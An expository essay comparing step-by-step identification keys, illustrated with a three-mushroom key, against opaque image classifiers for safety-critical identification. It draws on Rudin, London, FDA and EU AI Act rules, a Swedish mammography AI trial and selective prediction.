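# Checkable Steps or Opaque Classifiers in Safety-Critical Identification

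## How identification keys and image classifiers arrive at a name

Identification means finding the named group that an unknown thing belongs to, such as the species of a mushroom or the disease that caused a spot on a scan. Naturalists have long used identification keys, which lead to a name through questions about features the user can observe. An image classifier is a computer model that returns a name directly from a photograph. A walker with a phone can now get a species name this way in a second or two.

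Someone who doubts a name reached through a key can recheck each answer that led to it, but a classifier usually offers no steps to recheck. This matters little for a garden flower but more for a wild mushroom, since some foragers have fallen ill after eating mushrooms that an app had identified as edible. Doctors face a similar problem with medical images. Researchers disagree about whether AI used for such purposes should have to show intermediate features that a person can check, or whether testing how often its answers are right is enough.

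### Features and couplets

Hagedorn, Rambold and Martellos note in *Types of identification keys* that biologists recognise about 900,000 groups of insects alone, while an educated English speaker knows roughly 25,000 words. Nobody can memorise that many groups, and comparing a specimen with each one in turn would take far too long. A key shortens the search by repeatedly dividing the possibilities into smaller sets. In the usual two-way key, each step is a couplet, a pair of contrasting statements about one or more features. A feature is any observable property that people have named, such as hairy leaves or a white spore print. The user picks the statement that fits the specimen, which leads to another couplet or to a name.

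If every couplet splits the remaining species in half, *n* couplets can separate about 2ⁿ species, so sixty-four species take six steps. In *Principles of interactive keys*, Dallwitz, Paine and Zurcher (2000) calculated that a key that splits off one species at a time would need an average of 32.5 steps for the same number. D. V. Osborne proved in 1963 that even two-way splits give the shortest average route to a name. In *Botanical Keys Generated by Computer*, Pankhurst (1971) used that theorem as a rule of thumb for a program that wrote keys, but noted that real features rarely divide species so evenly. Key writers also have to consider how reliably people read a feature. A good early couplet uses a feature that is easy to see and hard to mistake, even if it divides the species unevenly.

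In a single-access key, the author fixes the order of the couplets. In a multi-access key, the user chooses which features to enter and in what order, and the species that do not match are eliminated. Before home computers, people did this with punched cards. *The dual polyclave* (Payne, Lamacraft and White, 1981) describes how the user stacks the cards for the observed features and holds the stack to the light. Each position where light passes through every card represents a species that is still possible.

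The fixed-order key is much older. Historians usually credit Jean-Baptiste Lamarck with making the first one in 1778. Lawrence Griffing argues that the Englishman Richard Waller made a pictorial one in 1689, and Chaffey, in *Answer*, finds his argument convincing. Tree-shaped diagrams for the same purpose are older still. *The treeness of the tree of historical trees of life* lists one in Conrad Gesner's *History of Animals* of 1555.

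### A key to three mushrooms

An example with three mushrooms shows what the steps involve. The death cap (*Amanita phalloides*) is deadly. The paddy straw mushroom (*Volvariella volvacea*), a common food in East and Southeast Asia, looks much like it when young. The field mushroom (*Agaricus campestris*) is a widely eaten grassland species. Five features are enough to describe them here. The volva is a cup-like sac at the base of the stem. Gills are "free" if they stop short of the stem and "attached" if they reach it. A spore print is the coloured deposit that a cap leaves on paper.

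| | Gills | Volva | Spore print | Mature gill colour | Ring on stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap | free | present | white | white | present |
| Paddy straw mushroom | free | present | pink | pink | absent |
| Field mushroom | free | absent | dark brown | dark brown | present |

A single-access key needs only the first three of these features:

- **1a.** Gills attached to the stem: none of these species, stop here.
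- **1b.** Gills free: go to 2.
- **2a.** No volva: field mushroom.
- **2b.** Volva present: go to 3.
- **3a.** Spore print white: death cap.
- **3b.** Spore print pink: paddy straw mushroom.

All three mushrooms have free gills, so gill attachment does not separate them. Couplet 1 uses it to exclude some mushrooms the key does not cover, such as the Entolomataceae, a family with pink spores like those of the paddy straw mushroom but with attached gills. It does not exclude the yellow stainer, a poisonous relative of the field mushroom, which someone following the key would identify as a field mushroom. A key this short is therefore unsafe for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

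Some of these steps are easier for a second person to recheck than others. She can slice the mushroom lengthwise to see how the gills meet the stem. She can also make a spore print by laying the cap gill-side down on paper for some hours, and the print lasts, so anyone can examine it the next day. The volva is harder to check because it often sits partly or wholly underground. If the forager cut the stem at soil level and left the volva behind, nobody at the kitchen table can confirm the answer "no volva".

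A photograph from above shows none of the three features. A photograph of a specimen dug up with its base and cut in half would show two of them, but only a spore print shows the third, spore colour. Gill colour is a poor substitute, because the gills of a young paddy straw mushroom are white too.

### How errors build up

Suppose the forager misses the volva on a death cap. Couplet 2 leads her to "field mushroom", and she never takes the spore print that would have exposed the mistake, because couplet 3 is on the other branch. One wrong answer has led to a misidentification, although she might have answered every other question correctly.

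Longer keys give the user more chances to make a mistake. If a user answers each couplet correctly with probability *p*, and errors at different couplets are independent, the chance of getting through *n* couplets without a mistake is *p*ⁿ. In Pankhurst's example, a key to 50 species takes about six couplets and the user has a 0.9 chance of answering each correctly, so the chance of making no mistakes is 0.9⁶, or about one half. Ten couplets are enough in principle for a thousand species, but a user who answers each correctly 95% of the time will reach the right name only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599). To be right 95% of the time over ten couplets, the user would need to answer each correctly about 99.5% of the time. Pankhurst thought this was one reason keys to more than a few hundred groups are rare.

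Multiplying the accuracies of the steps treats errors as independent, which is a simplification. Errors tend to cluster because a hurried user or an odd specimen can cause several wrong answers in one run, so more runs are error-free than the multiplication predicts.

Morse, Tardivel and Spicer (1996) had 72 zoology students at the University of Sheffield, all but one of them new to woodlice, each identify one live woodlouse from one of three species, with 24 students per species. Of each 24, 20 correctly named the species that took six couplets to reach, 19 the one that took seven, and 14 the one that took eleven. People who get each couplet right 95 to 97% of the time would produce roughly these results. The number of couplets may not explain the differences, though, because a third of the students used a multi-access key, where the number of couplets is irrelevant, and Morse and colleagues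 point out that the two easier species may simply look more distinctive.

The students' confidence was a fair guide to whether they were right, but not a safe one to rely on. Three of the 21 who called their answer "definitely correct" were wrong. No one rated an answer as probably incorrect, although 19 of the 72 answers were wrong. Students who got the right name took about four and a half minutes longer on average, perhaps because they were more careful or because they went on to compare the animal with the description of the species. Dallwitz and colleagues recommend making that comparison after any identification.

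### Keys that survive a wrong answer

The author of a printed key can guard against mistakes in several ways. Pankhurst favours putting more than one feature in each statement, so that a misreading of one is likely to clash with another. If 2a in the mushroom key read "no volva and spore print dark brown", a death cap with an overlooked volva would fit neither half of the couplet, and the forager would know that something was wrong. (Users often look at only one of the features to save effort, Pankhurst concedes, and the safeguard then vanishes.)

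Another method is to list a species a second time, under the answer people are likely to give by mistake. In the example, 2a would lead to a new couplet on spore colour, with "white: death cap, volva overlooked" as one of its outcomes. Dallwitz and colleagues note that every such duplicate lengthens the key. Extra couplets also add chances of error, so the author can include only a few and has to guess where they will help most. *Incorporating checks against observer error into identification keys* (Payne and Preece, 1977) is devoted to the problem of users' mistakes.

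Computerized multi-access keys handle errors more generally. The program stores a table like the one above and counts the mismatches between each species and the specimen. Normally one mismatch eliminates a species. In Intkey, the program that Dallwitz and colleagues describe, the user can raise a setting called "Tolerance" so that a species is eliminated only after two or three mismatches. It does not matter which answer caused a mismatch, or whether the user or the table was wrong.

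The forager with the death cap enters free gills, no volva, a white print, white gills and a ring. With no mismatches allowed, all three species are eliminated, so she knows there is a mistake somewhere. With one mismatch allowed, only the death cap remains. It disagrees with her entries only on the volva, while the field mushroom disagrees on print and gill colour, and the paddy straw mushroom on everything except free gills. This works because any two species in the table differ in at least three features, so a single misreading still leaves a specimen closer to the right species than to any other.

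The protection depends on entering more than the minimum number of features. If she had stopped after "no volva" and "ring present", the field mushroom would have matched perfectly and the program would have had no mismatch to report. The user also has to turn tolerance on. Genstat's IDENTIFY procedure, a similar tool in a statistics package, allows no mistakes by default, and Intkey users typically raise the setting only after finding that a name is wrong.

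Some identification programs grey out any answer that no remaining species would fit. Dallwitz and colleagues object that this steers users towards answers that agree with their earlier entries, when a conflicting answer would have revealed that one of those entries was false.

When a key lets users check features in any order, an expert who spots a rare feature can reach a name perhaps ten times faster than with a fixed-order key, according to Hagedorn and colleagues, but a beginner may not know which feature to check next. A beginner with a fixed-order key can also get stuck at a couplet about a part that the specimen lacks. In the woodlouse experiment, students gave 19 correct names out of 24 with the multi-access key, 18 with the paper key, and 16 with an on-screen version of the paper key. These differences are weak evidence that one key works better than another, because so few students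 took part. The multi-access key was also at a disadvantage, because Morse and colleagues filled its table from the printed key alone and left many cells blank.

### From pixels to a score

An image classifier receives a colour photograph as a list of numbers giving the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel. A photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size, becomes 150,528 numbers. The classifier is usually a neural network, which does its calculations in layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative totals with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces one raw score for each class, or name on the model's list.

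A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If the raw scores were 4 for field mushroom, 2 for death cap and 1 for paddy straw mushroom, softmax would give about 84%, 11% and 4%. An app might display only the species with the highest percentage, with or without the percentage itself.

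A training program sets the weights by running through a large collection of labelled photographs and adjusting them a little at a time, in whichever direction raises the score of the correct label. This process doesn't require any number inside the network to stand for "volva" or "free gills". Some numbers may track such features, and others may track the grass behind the mushroom, if most of the field mushrooms in the collection stood in grass. The score measures how strongly the whole calculation favoured one label over the others on the list. The user sees the same 84% whichever features produced it, so a high score is not a reason for the name. A model of this kind, which turns an input into a label without intermediate steps that a person can inspect, is an opaque classifier.

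The percentages also depend on the model's list of species. A photograph of a species not on the list, or of a tennis ball, still produces scores that add up to 100%, and one of them may be high. A score of 84% is a probability in the ordinary sense only if someone has checked that about 84% of photographs with that score were named correctly. Even then, the result holds only for photographs like the ones tested.

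Running the same photograph through the same model again gives the same score, so it does not help to check the identification. Someone using a key can look at the base of the stem again and may find a volva they missed the first time.

### When mistakes have unequal costs

An identification is safety-critical when one kind of mistake is far more harmful than the other and can cause injury or death. Mistaking a death cap for a field mushroom can kill the person who eats it, whereas the opposite mistake only wastes a meal.

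Let *B* be the benefit of eating an edible mushroom, *L* the loss from eating a poisonous one, and *p* the probability that the mushroom in hand is poisonous. Not eating it is worth zero. Eating it is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* on average, which is positive only if

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If the loss is 10,000 times the benefit, the limit is 1/10,001, just under 0.01%. This ratio is only an illustration, and many people would set it higher. The imaginary classifier above, with 11% on the death cap, is more than a thousand times over the limit. Even a classifier that gives an edible species a well-calibrated probability of 99% may leave a 1% chance of poison, about 100 times the limit. Eating at that risk would bring an average net loss of about 99*B* per mushroom.

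The relevant risk is that the mushroom is poisonous, which is different from the risk that its name is wrong. Mistaking a paddy straw mushroom for a field mushroom does the eater no harm, because both are edible. Overall accuracy counts this mistake the same as a fatal one, so one method can be much more dangerous than another with the same accuracy.

Anyone can reduce the more harmful kind of error by demanding stronger evidence, but they will also reject more good specimens. *Characterisation of false-positive observations in botanical surveys* documents this trade-off among botanists who took a field test that penalised wrong names. Participants at every skill level reported plants that were not there. A stricter threshold for accepting records sharply reduced these false reports but missed more of the plants that were present.

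A further observation can lower the probability of poison much more than a stricter threshold on the same evidence. To take invented numbers, suppose a classifier leaves a 1% chance that a mushroom is a death cap and a 99% chance that it is a field mushroom. The forager takes a spore print and reads it as dark brown. If she would read 0.1% of death cap prints and 99% of field mushroom prints that way, the chance of a death cap falls to about 1 in 98,000, well below the limit. The calculation fails if whatever misled the classifier also misleads the person reading the print. A print on paper is fairly safe from this because it adds information missing from the photograph.

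### Visible, faithful and checkable

People who call an identification "explainable" may mean that its steps are visible, faithful, or checkable. A step is visible if the user can see it, and faithful if it was part of what produced the name. It is checkable for a given user if that user can compare it with the specimen and tell whether it is true.

A printed key makes its steps visible, and if the user follows them honestly, they show how she actually reached the name. Users do not always do so. A forager who has already decided that she has found field mushrooms can choose whichever answers lead to that name, so her answers merely justify her guess.

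Software can separate visibility from faithfulness more thoroughly. An app could compute a name straight from the pixels, then print "no volva, brown gills" beside it because those are the textbook features of that species. The list would be visible and might be true of the specimen, but the app would not have used it to choose the name. A chatbot that names a mushroom from a photograph and adds a paragraph of reasons may be doing the same thing. The weights and sums inside an opaque classifier are faithful in the strictest sense, because they produce the answer, but no user could understand them. Concept bottleneck models are designed to make the reasoning both visible and faithful by first predicting a list of named features and then computing the name from that list alone.

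Whether a step is checkable depends on the user and the specimen as well as on the software. Someone who has never heard the term "gills free" can't check it, and checking a feature of the spores may require a microscope. If an app displayed "volva: absent" and really based its answer on that, an experienced mushroom hunter holding the whole specimen could quickly correct a mistake, but a beginner who had left the base of the stem in the ground could not.

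## The case for requiring checkable steps

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes probably the best-known argument against using opaque models where mistakes do serious harm. She defines a "black box" as a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or whose owner keeps its workings secret. An interpretable model has a form that people in the field can follow, such as a short list of rules. Many developers build a black box first and add explanations later. Rudin argues that they should build an interpretable model from the start, because added explanations are unreliable and black boxes are often no more accurate.

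### Why explanations added later can mislead

A common way to explain a black box is to build a second, simpler model that imitates its answers. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because a simple model that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. If the two models agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user usually cannot tell which cases those are.

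Two models can also agree on the answers while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica fitted a model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that race correlates with age and criminal record in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce scores computed without it. Similarly, the rule "brown gills, so field mushroom" might match nearly every answer of a classifier that relied on the grass in the background.

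To explain an image classifier's score, developers often use a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the photograph that most affected the score. Rudin shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. Likewise, if a map highlighted the base of a mushroom's stem, the user wouldn't be able to tell whether the network had detected a volva or the lack of one.

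### Accuracy without opacity

Rudin argues that interpretable models are not necessarily less accurate than opaque ones, which matters because developers accept opaque models largely for their expected accuracy. In data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models helped the team find faults in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

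Rudin suspects that accurate, simple models exist in many fields. Many models usually fit a limited dataset almost equally well, and a large set of good models probably includes one that people can understand. She offers this as a theory, and concedes that finding the simple model can take a lot of computing and expert labour.

Her evidence is strongest for tables, where each column, unlike a pixel, already has a meaning, such as "number of prior arrests". For photographs, she points to a bird classifier she built with colleagues, which compares patches of a new picture with patches from its training pictures, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities to identify the bird. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they are based on. The comparisons are faithful because they produce the answer, but they are harder to check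 than a couplet. A user can see that the software treated two heads as similar, but not whether the similarity was in colour, stripes or beak shape. Other researchers have measured what is lost by using named features instead.

Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She allows that some field might need a black box but had not come across one. She and David Carlson argue in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions unless it is absolutely necessary, and that it may never be. They say machine learning developed on low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting and placing advertisements, whereas in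 high-stakes tasks "even one false negative or one false positive could be too many."

That last argument also counts against interpretable models, since they make mistakes too, and a less accurate one makes more of them. The stricter rule avoids this problem by applying only where performance is equal. For mushrooms, though, equal performance would have to mean that both models pass equally few poisonous species as edible, not just that they have the same overall accuracy.

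### What a checklist can do

Rudin wants the displayed reasons to be faithful to how the software reached its answer. But people want visible steps for several purposes, and some of these require only a checklist of features that the specimen should have if the name is right, whether or not the software used them.

One purpose of checkable steps is to let users catch a mistake before acting on it. Suppose an app identifies a death cap as a field mushroom and lists the textbook features of a field mushroom. A forager who digs up the base and finds a volva, which field mushrooms lack, knows the identification is wrong, even if the app never considered the volva. The textbook list may even be more useful to her than the app's real reasons, if those were the cap's shape and the surrounding grass. The list has to include features that distinguish the named species from its dangerous lookalikes.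 Free gills would not help here, because death caps have them too. The forager also has to examine the specimen herself, because a list generated from the name will match the name even when the identification is wrong.

Steps can also prompt people to add evidence that the model lacks. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. If the model were transparent, they could see the omission and allow for it. A mushroom checklist can include a spore print, which adds evidence regardless of which features of the photograph the classifier used.

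Knowing what evidence a classifier used makes a difference when new evidence might overlap with it. Suppose a classifier gives odds of 99 to 1 that a mushroom is a field mushroom rather than a death cap, and brown gills are 20 times as likely on a field mushroom (both numbers are invented). If the classifier's evidence had nothing to do with gill colour, a forager who sees brown gills can multiply the odds by 20, to 1,980 to 1. If the classifier had already taken full account of the gills, the odds are still 99 to 1, and multiplying them would count the same evidence twice. She needs a faithful account of the classifier's evidence to tell which case applies.

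A checklist can also teach. A beginner who learns to dig up the base of a mushroom and look for a volva can check for one without the app next time. If a classifier relied on grass, steps that faithfully described its reasoning would teach her something dangerous. She would need the model's real reasons only if it had found a useful pattern that experts had missed.

### Where only a faithful step will do

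An investigator assigning responsibility for a poisoning would want to know whether the software misread the volva or read it correctly and then drew the wrong conclusion. A record of steps can settle this only if the software actually used those steps. Rudin is concerned with incentives, since a company can profit from a complicated, secret score while a prisoner serves extra years because of a mistake in it. Visible steps can also help a company shift blame to its customers. If it displays "check for a volva", it can argue that a poisoned customer should have checked, even if it knows that few customers do.

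People who contest a decision by attacking the stated reasons also need those reasons to be faithful, because disproving a reason achieves little if it played no part in the decision. Rudin notes that if people mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain an error. With 130 independent entries the share is about 73%, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs. Most of that difference comes from the length of the survey, and a transparent formula with 130 inputs would have just as many typing errors. But a defendant who can see the entries and how each one counts can find the error and ask for a new calculation. This matters more in courts and hospitals than in foraging, because a forager has nobody to appeal to.

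### The US exemption for reviewable advice

US law already gives developers a reason to let doctors check the basis of medical software's advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include much diagnostic software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted software that meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors.
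2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records or clinical studies.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The current version of FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), explains how the agency reads these criteria. For the fourth criterion, it recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's inputs, its general method, the data behind that method and the validation results. The software should also point out missing or unexpected patient data. FDA adds that it helps the professional to see how the logic applied to a particular patient, for example which details in the record matched which criteria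 in a treatment guideline. Such matching is close to the steps of a key. Much of the other recommended information is evidence about tested accuracy, which a doctor could study carefully without being able to recheck a single answer.

FDA's recommendations include no test of whether the displayed reasons are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the software reached its output. In the transcript of a March town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an FDA official confirms that software built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review. Even if the software's reasons are not faithful, a doctor who reviews them could still catch an error, as with a checklist.

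Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. FDA also considers that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. The 2022 guidance treated urgency under both the third and fourth criteria, while the 2026 revision treats it only under the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) comments that this change does not alter FDA's overall approach, and that FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. However, the revision did relax FDA's position on software that gives a single recommendation. FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements against such software, provided that only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other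 criteria.

Software that analyses medical images cannot use the exemption, however clearly it shows its steps, because it fails the first criterion. FDA counts any image that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image, even if someone took it for another reason. In one of FDA's examples, a program that lists possible diagnoses according to the size, shape and appearance of an abnormality in an image is a regulated device, even though a doctor could look at the same abnormality and compare it with the list.

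In an example from the town hall, a program takes a radiologist's findings and drafts a summary with a recommended diagnosis based on clinical guidelines. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for this program if only one diagnosis is clinically appropriate and a professional reviews and finalises the result. If the program also derives the findings from the image, it becomes a device that FDA oversees. The first version resembles an identification key, since a person observes the features and the program only uses them to reach a diagnosis. FDA would oversee a concept bottleneck model for X-rays, because the model's first part derives findings from the image.

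Makers of opaque classifiers can still sell them if they meet FDA's requirements for devices, which can include clearance or approval before sale. The exemption from device regulation covers only tools for professionals, so software that advises patients does not qualify. A mushroom app for foragers is unlikely to count as a medical device.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for high-risk AI systems. In its original wording, Article 13 requires the companies that develop these systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, which includes being able to interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an answer. Neither article specifically requires intermediate features, so an opaque classifier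 with thorough instructions might comply.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Medical devices are in the later group, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Commission can also limit specific duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection.

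Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* lets a person affected by a decision demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if a deployer based the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights. The Omnibus left the right's start date at 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

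A classifier for medical scans normally counts as high-risk through Annex I, so Article 86 would usually give the patient no right to an explanation. A mushroom app is on neither list. Even where the right applies, the phrase "clear and meaningful" doesn't settle whether an explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model, a question Rudin raised about the EU's earlier data protection law.

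### Steps that nobody checks

A company can satisfy a rule that requires visible steps by displaying steps that nobody checks. If an app listed five features under every name and its customers scrolled past them to the word "edible", the company would have complied, and perhaps gained a defence in court, without preventing any poisonings. The list might even make people more confident in a wrong name. Rudin warns that added explanations can likewise create false confidence in both the black box and the explanation.

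The American exemption is open to this objection. FDA recognises automation bias, but most of its advice on independent review concerns what developers should show the professional. The guidance mentions that some developers may need to run usability tests. When someone asked at the March town hall what kind of test would be adequate, an official replied that FDA had no specific recommendations.

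Supporters of interpretable models can reply that people other than the end user also check the model. Both of Rudin's proposed rules concern the model itself, so a company could not meet the stricter one by printing features under an opaque classifier's answer. Developers, hospitals and regulators can examine an interpretable model before anyone relies on it. If they find it is right for the wrong reason, they can correct it for every later user, including those who never read the steps. In the New York project, the analysts found the errors by reading the models.

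This reply works well for faults that recur, but less well for a single misread specimen. An auditor might establish that a model relies on the volva and reads it correctly in 98% of test photographs, but only someone with access to the mushroom can discover that the model has misread today's photograph. For that case, a rule could require developers to show that real users catch wrong steps, an ability researchers have tested in both lay people and doctors. It could also require the app to withhold a name until the forager has entered what she found at the base of the stem, though she might still enter "no volva" without digging.

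## The case for relying on tested accuracy

Doctors have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, although nobody is certain how it works. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that hospitals should likewise accept an opaque AI model if careful tests show that it does its job. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable. It described London as a figurehead of the side arguing that it does not, and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

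### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

London's main point is that medical theories have been less reliable than tests of treatments. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning, but clinical trials proved them wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer, then stopped early because these people were developing cancer and dying more often than the control group. Doctors seldom know nearly all the causes involved, as engineers do when they explain why a bridge will hold. London therefore thinks doctors should give more weight to evidence that a treatment works than to explanations of why it should.

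Checkable steps can mislead in a similar way, as the three-mushroom key does with the yellow stainer. Only a test of the key on real specimens would show how often this happens.

If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because its doctors can follow it, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have needless tests. Rudin replies that interpretable models need not be less accurate. Blackman and Veerapen answer that requiring a model to be explainable can only narrow the choice, so the best explainable model can at most equal the best model overall. That is true of the best possible models, but developers have to choose among the models they have built, and Rudin's team improved its model by examining how it worked.

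London wants regulators to limit even an accurate model to the tasks on which it has been tested, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He argues that developers should test each model on data from several settings and compare it with current care in trials that measure patient outcomes, and that hospitals should keep auditing it afterwards.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, doubt the comparison with drugs, observing that medicine already demands different levels of understanding for different tools. For example, only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because it can fail in ways that someone has to control. They also call the choice between testing and explanation false, since a hospital can ask for both.

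Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, objects on behalf of patients. He borrows the example of an AI that ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. A doctor who can tell her only that the system is accurate cannot help her weigh the options. This objection is weaker for identification, because a patient's values affect what to do about a lump but not whether it is cancer.

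Blackman and Veerapen mostly side with London and defend opaque tools that a clinician uses alongside other knowledge, but they find the argument against autonomous opaque tools compelling. A forager who has an app and no other knowledge of mushrooms is closer to using an autonomous tool.

### Reasons for a single answer

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues added a second argument in 2021. As Cinà and colleagues report it, explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour, but doctors can't use them to decide whether to trust its output for a particular patient. Holm explains that this is partly because doctors who look at a heat map (a saliency map) of a lung scan tend to assume that the model relied on whatever they see in the highlighted area. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore want trust to rest on testing "across as many diverse and distinct populations as possible", with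 evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups don't do worse.

Others have since restated the position. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) warns that explanations can also lead doctors to dismiss a good model when its reasons clash with what they know, and instead recommends validation and studies of how the model affects decisions. The European Society for Organ Transplantation's *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* similarly says trust should depend on "performance, not promise". It asks developers to report results for each relevant patient group and to actively look for where their model does badly.

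The argument about heat maps does not fully apply to named features. Cinà and colleagues note that it applies mostly to images, where a single pixel means nothing, and much less to health records, where an entry like a glucose level has a clear meaning. "Volva: absent" is more like the glucose level. The forager knows what it means and can dig up the mushroom to check, though she may still misread what she sees or not bother to look.

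### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial close to what London asked for. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them spot cancers.

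The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The researchers had decided in advance to count the AI method as no worse if its rate was at most 20% higher than the control group's. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so it was 12% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI method met this criterion, but the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers.

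Radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so AI did not increase false alarms.

With about 53,000 women in each group, these rates imply that screening caught roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while interval cancers fell only from about 93 to 82. Interval cancers should have fallen much further if most of the 80 or so extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, so many of the extra cancers were probably growing slowly. Some of those would have become dangerous later, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have harmed anyone, and two years of follow-up is too short to tell which are which.

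The result gives a hospital good reason to use the system even if nobody there can explain how it scores a mammogram. Random assignment made the two groups comparable, so the higher detection rate is unlikely to come from differences between the women in them. If the AI had relied on an irrelevant pattern that made it miss many cancers, the harm would have shown up in the totals, even if nobody knew the cause.

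At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so it does not show that the AI could work alone. The results may not hold with other scanners or in another country. No group of radiologists received the same AI with a list of features, so the trial also does not show whether visible steps would have raised detection further or lowered it. The trial compared AI with current practice, but Rudin would also want it compared with an interpretable model.

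### Letting a model decline

An accuracy figure describes a group of cases, but a doctor or forager has to decide about one. In *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a 2020 talk by Ghassemi, her answer is that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong. A model can give some of this information without showing any steps.

In selective prediction, a model declines to answer when its confidence is below a set threshold. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) gives the standard definitions. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and risk is its average loss on those cases, which here just means its error rate. Suppose a classifier misnames 100 of 1,000 photographs, and that 85 of the errors are among the 300 photographs on which it is least confident. If it declines those 300, the figures are:

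| | Photographs | Misnamed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Answered | 700 | 15 | 2.1% |
| Declined | 300 | 85 | 28.3% |

Coverage has fallen to 70%, and the error rate on the answers given is about a fifth of what it was. But the classifier also withholds 215 correct names, and someone, perhaps an expert or a forager with a key, has to identify the 300 declined photographs.

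The best threshold for answering depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer. If a wrong answer causes a loss of *e*, declining causes a loss of *c*, and the model's top label is right with probability *q*, then answering causes an average loss of (1 − *q*)*e*, so declining is better whenever *q* is below 1 − *c*/*e*. This is Chow's rule, from 1970. If a wrong name is 20 times as harmful as no name, the model should answer only when its top label is at least 95% likely to be right.

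Selective prediction works well on standard tests. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2017 experiment by Geifman and El-Yaniv on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By answering only 60% of the time, their model cut its "top-5" error (how often the right label is not among its five best guesses) to 2%. *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025) adds that Geifman and El-Yaniv's method can, with high probability, keep the error rate below a limit the user chooses. This guarantee assumes that new photographs resemble those used to set the threshold for answering.

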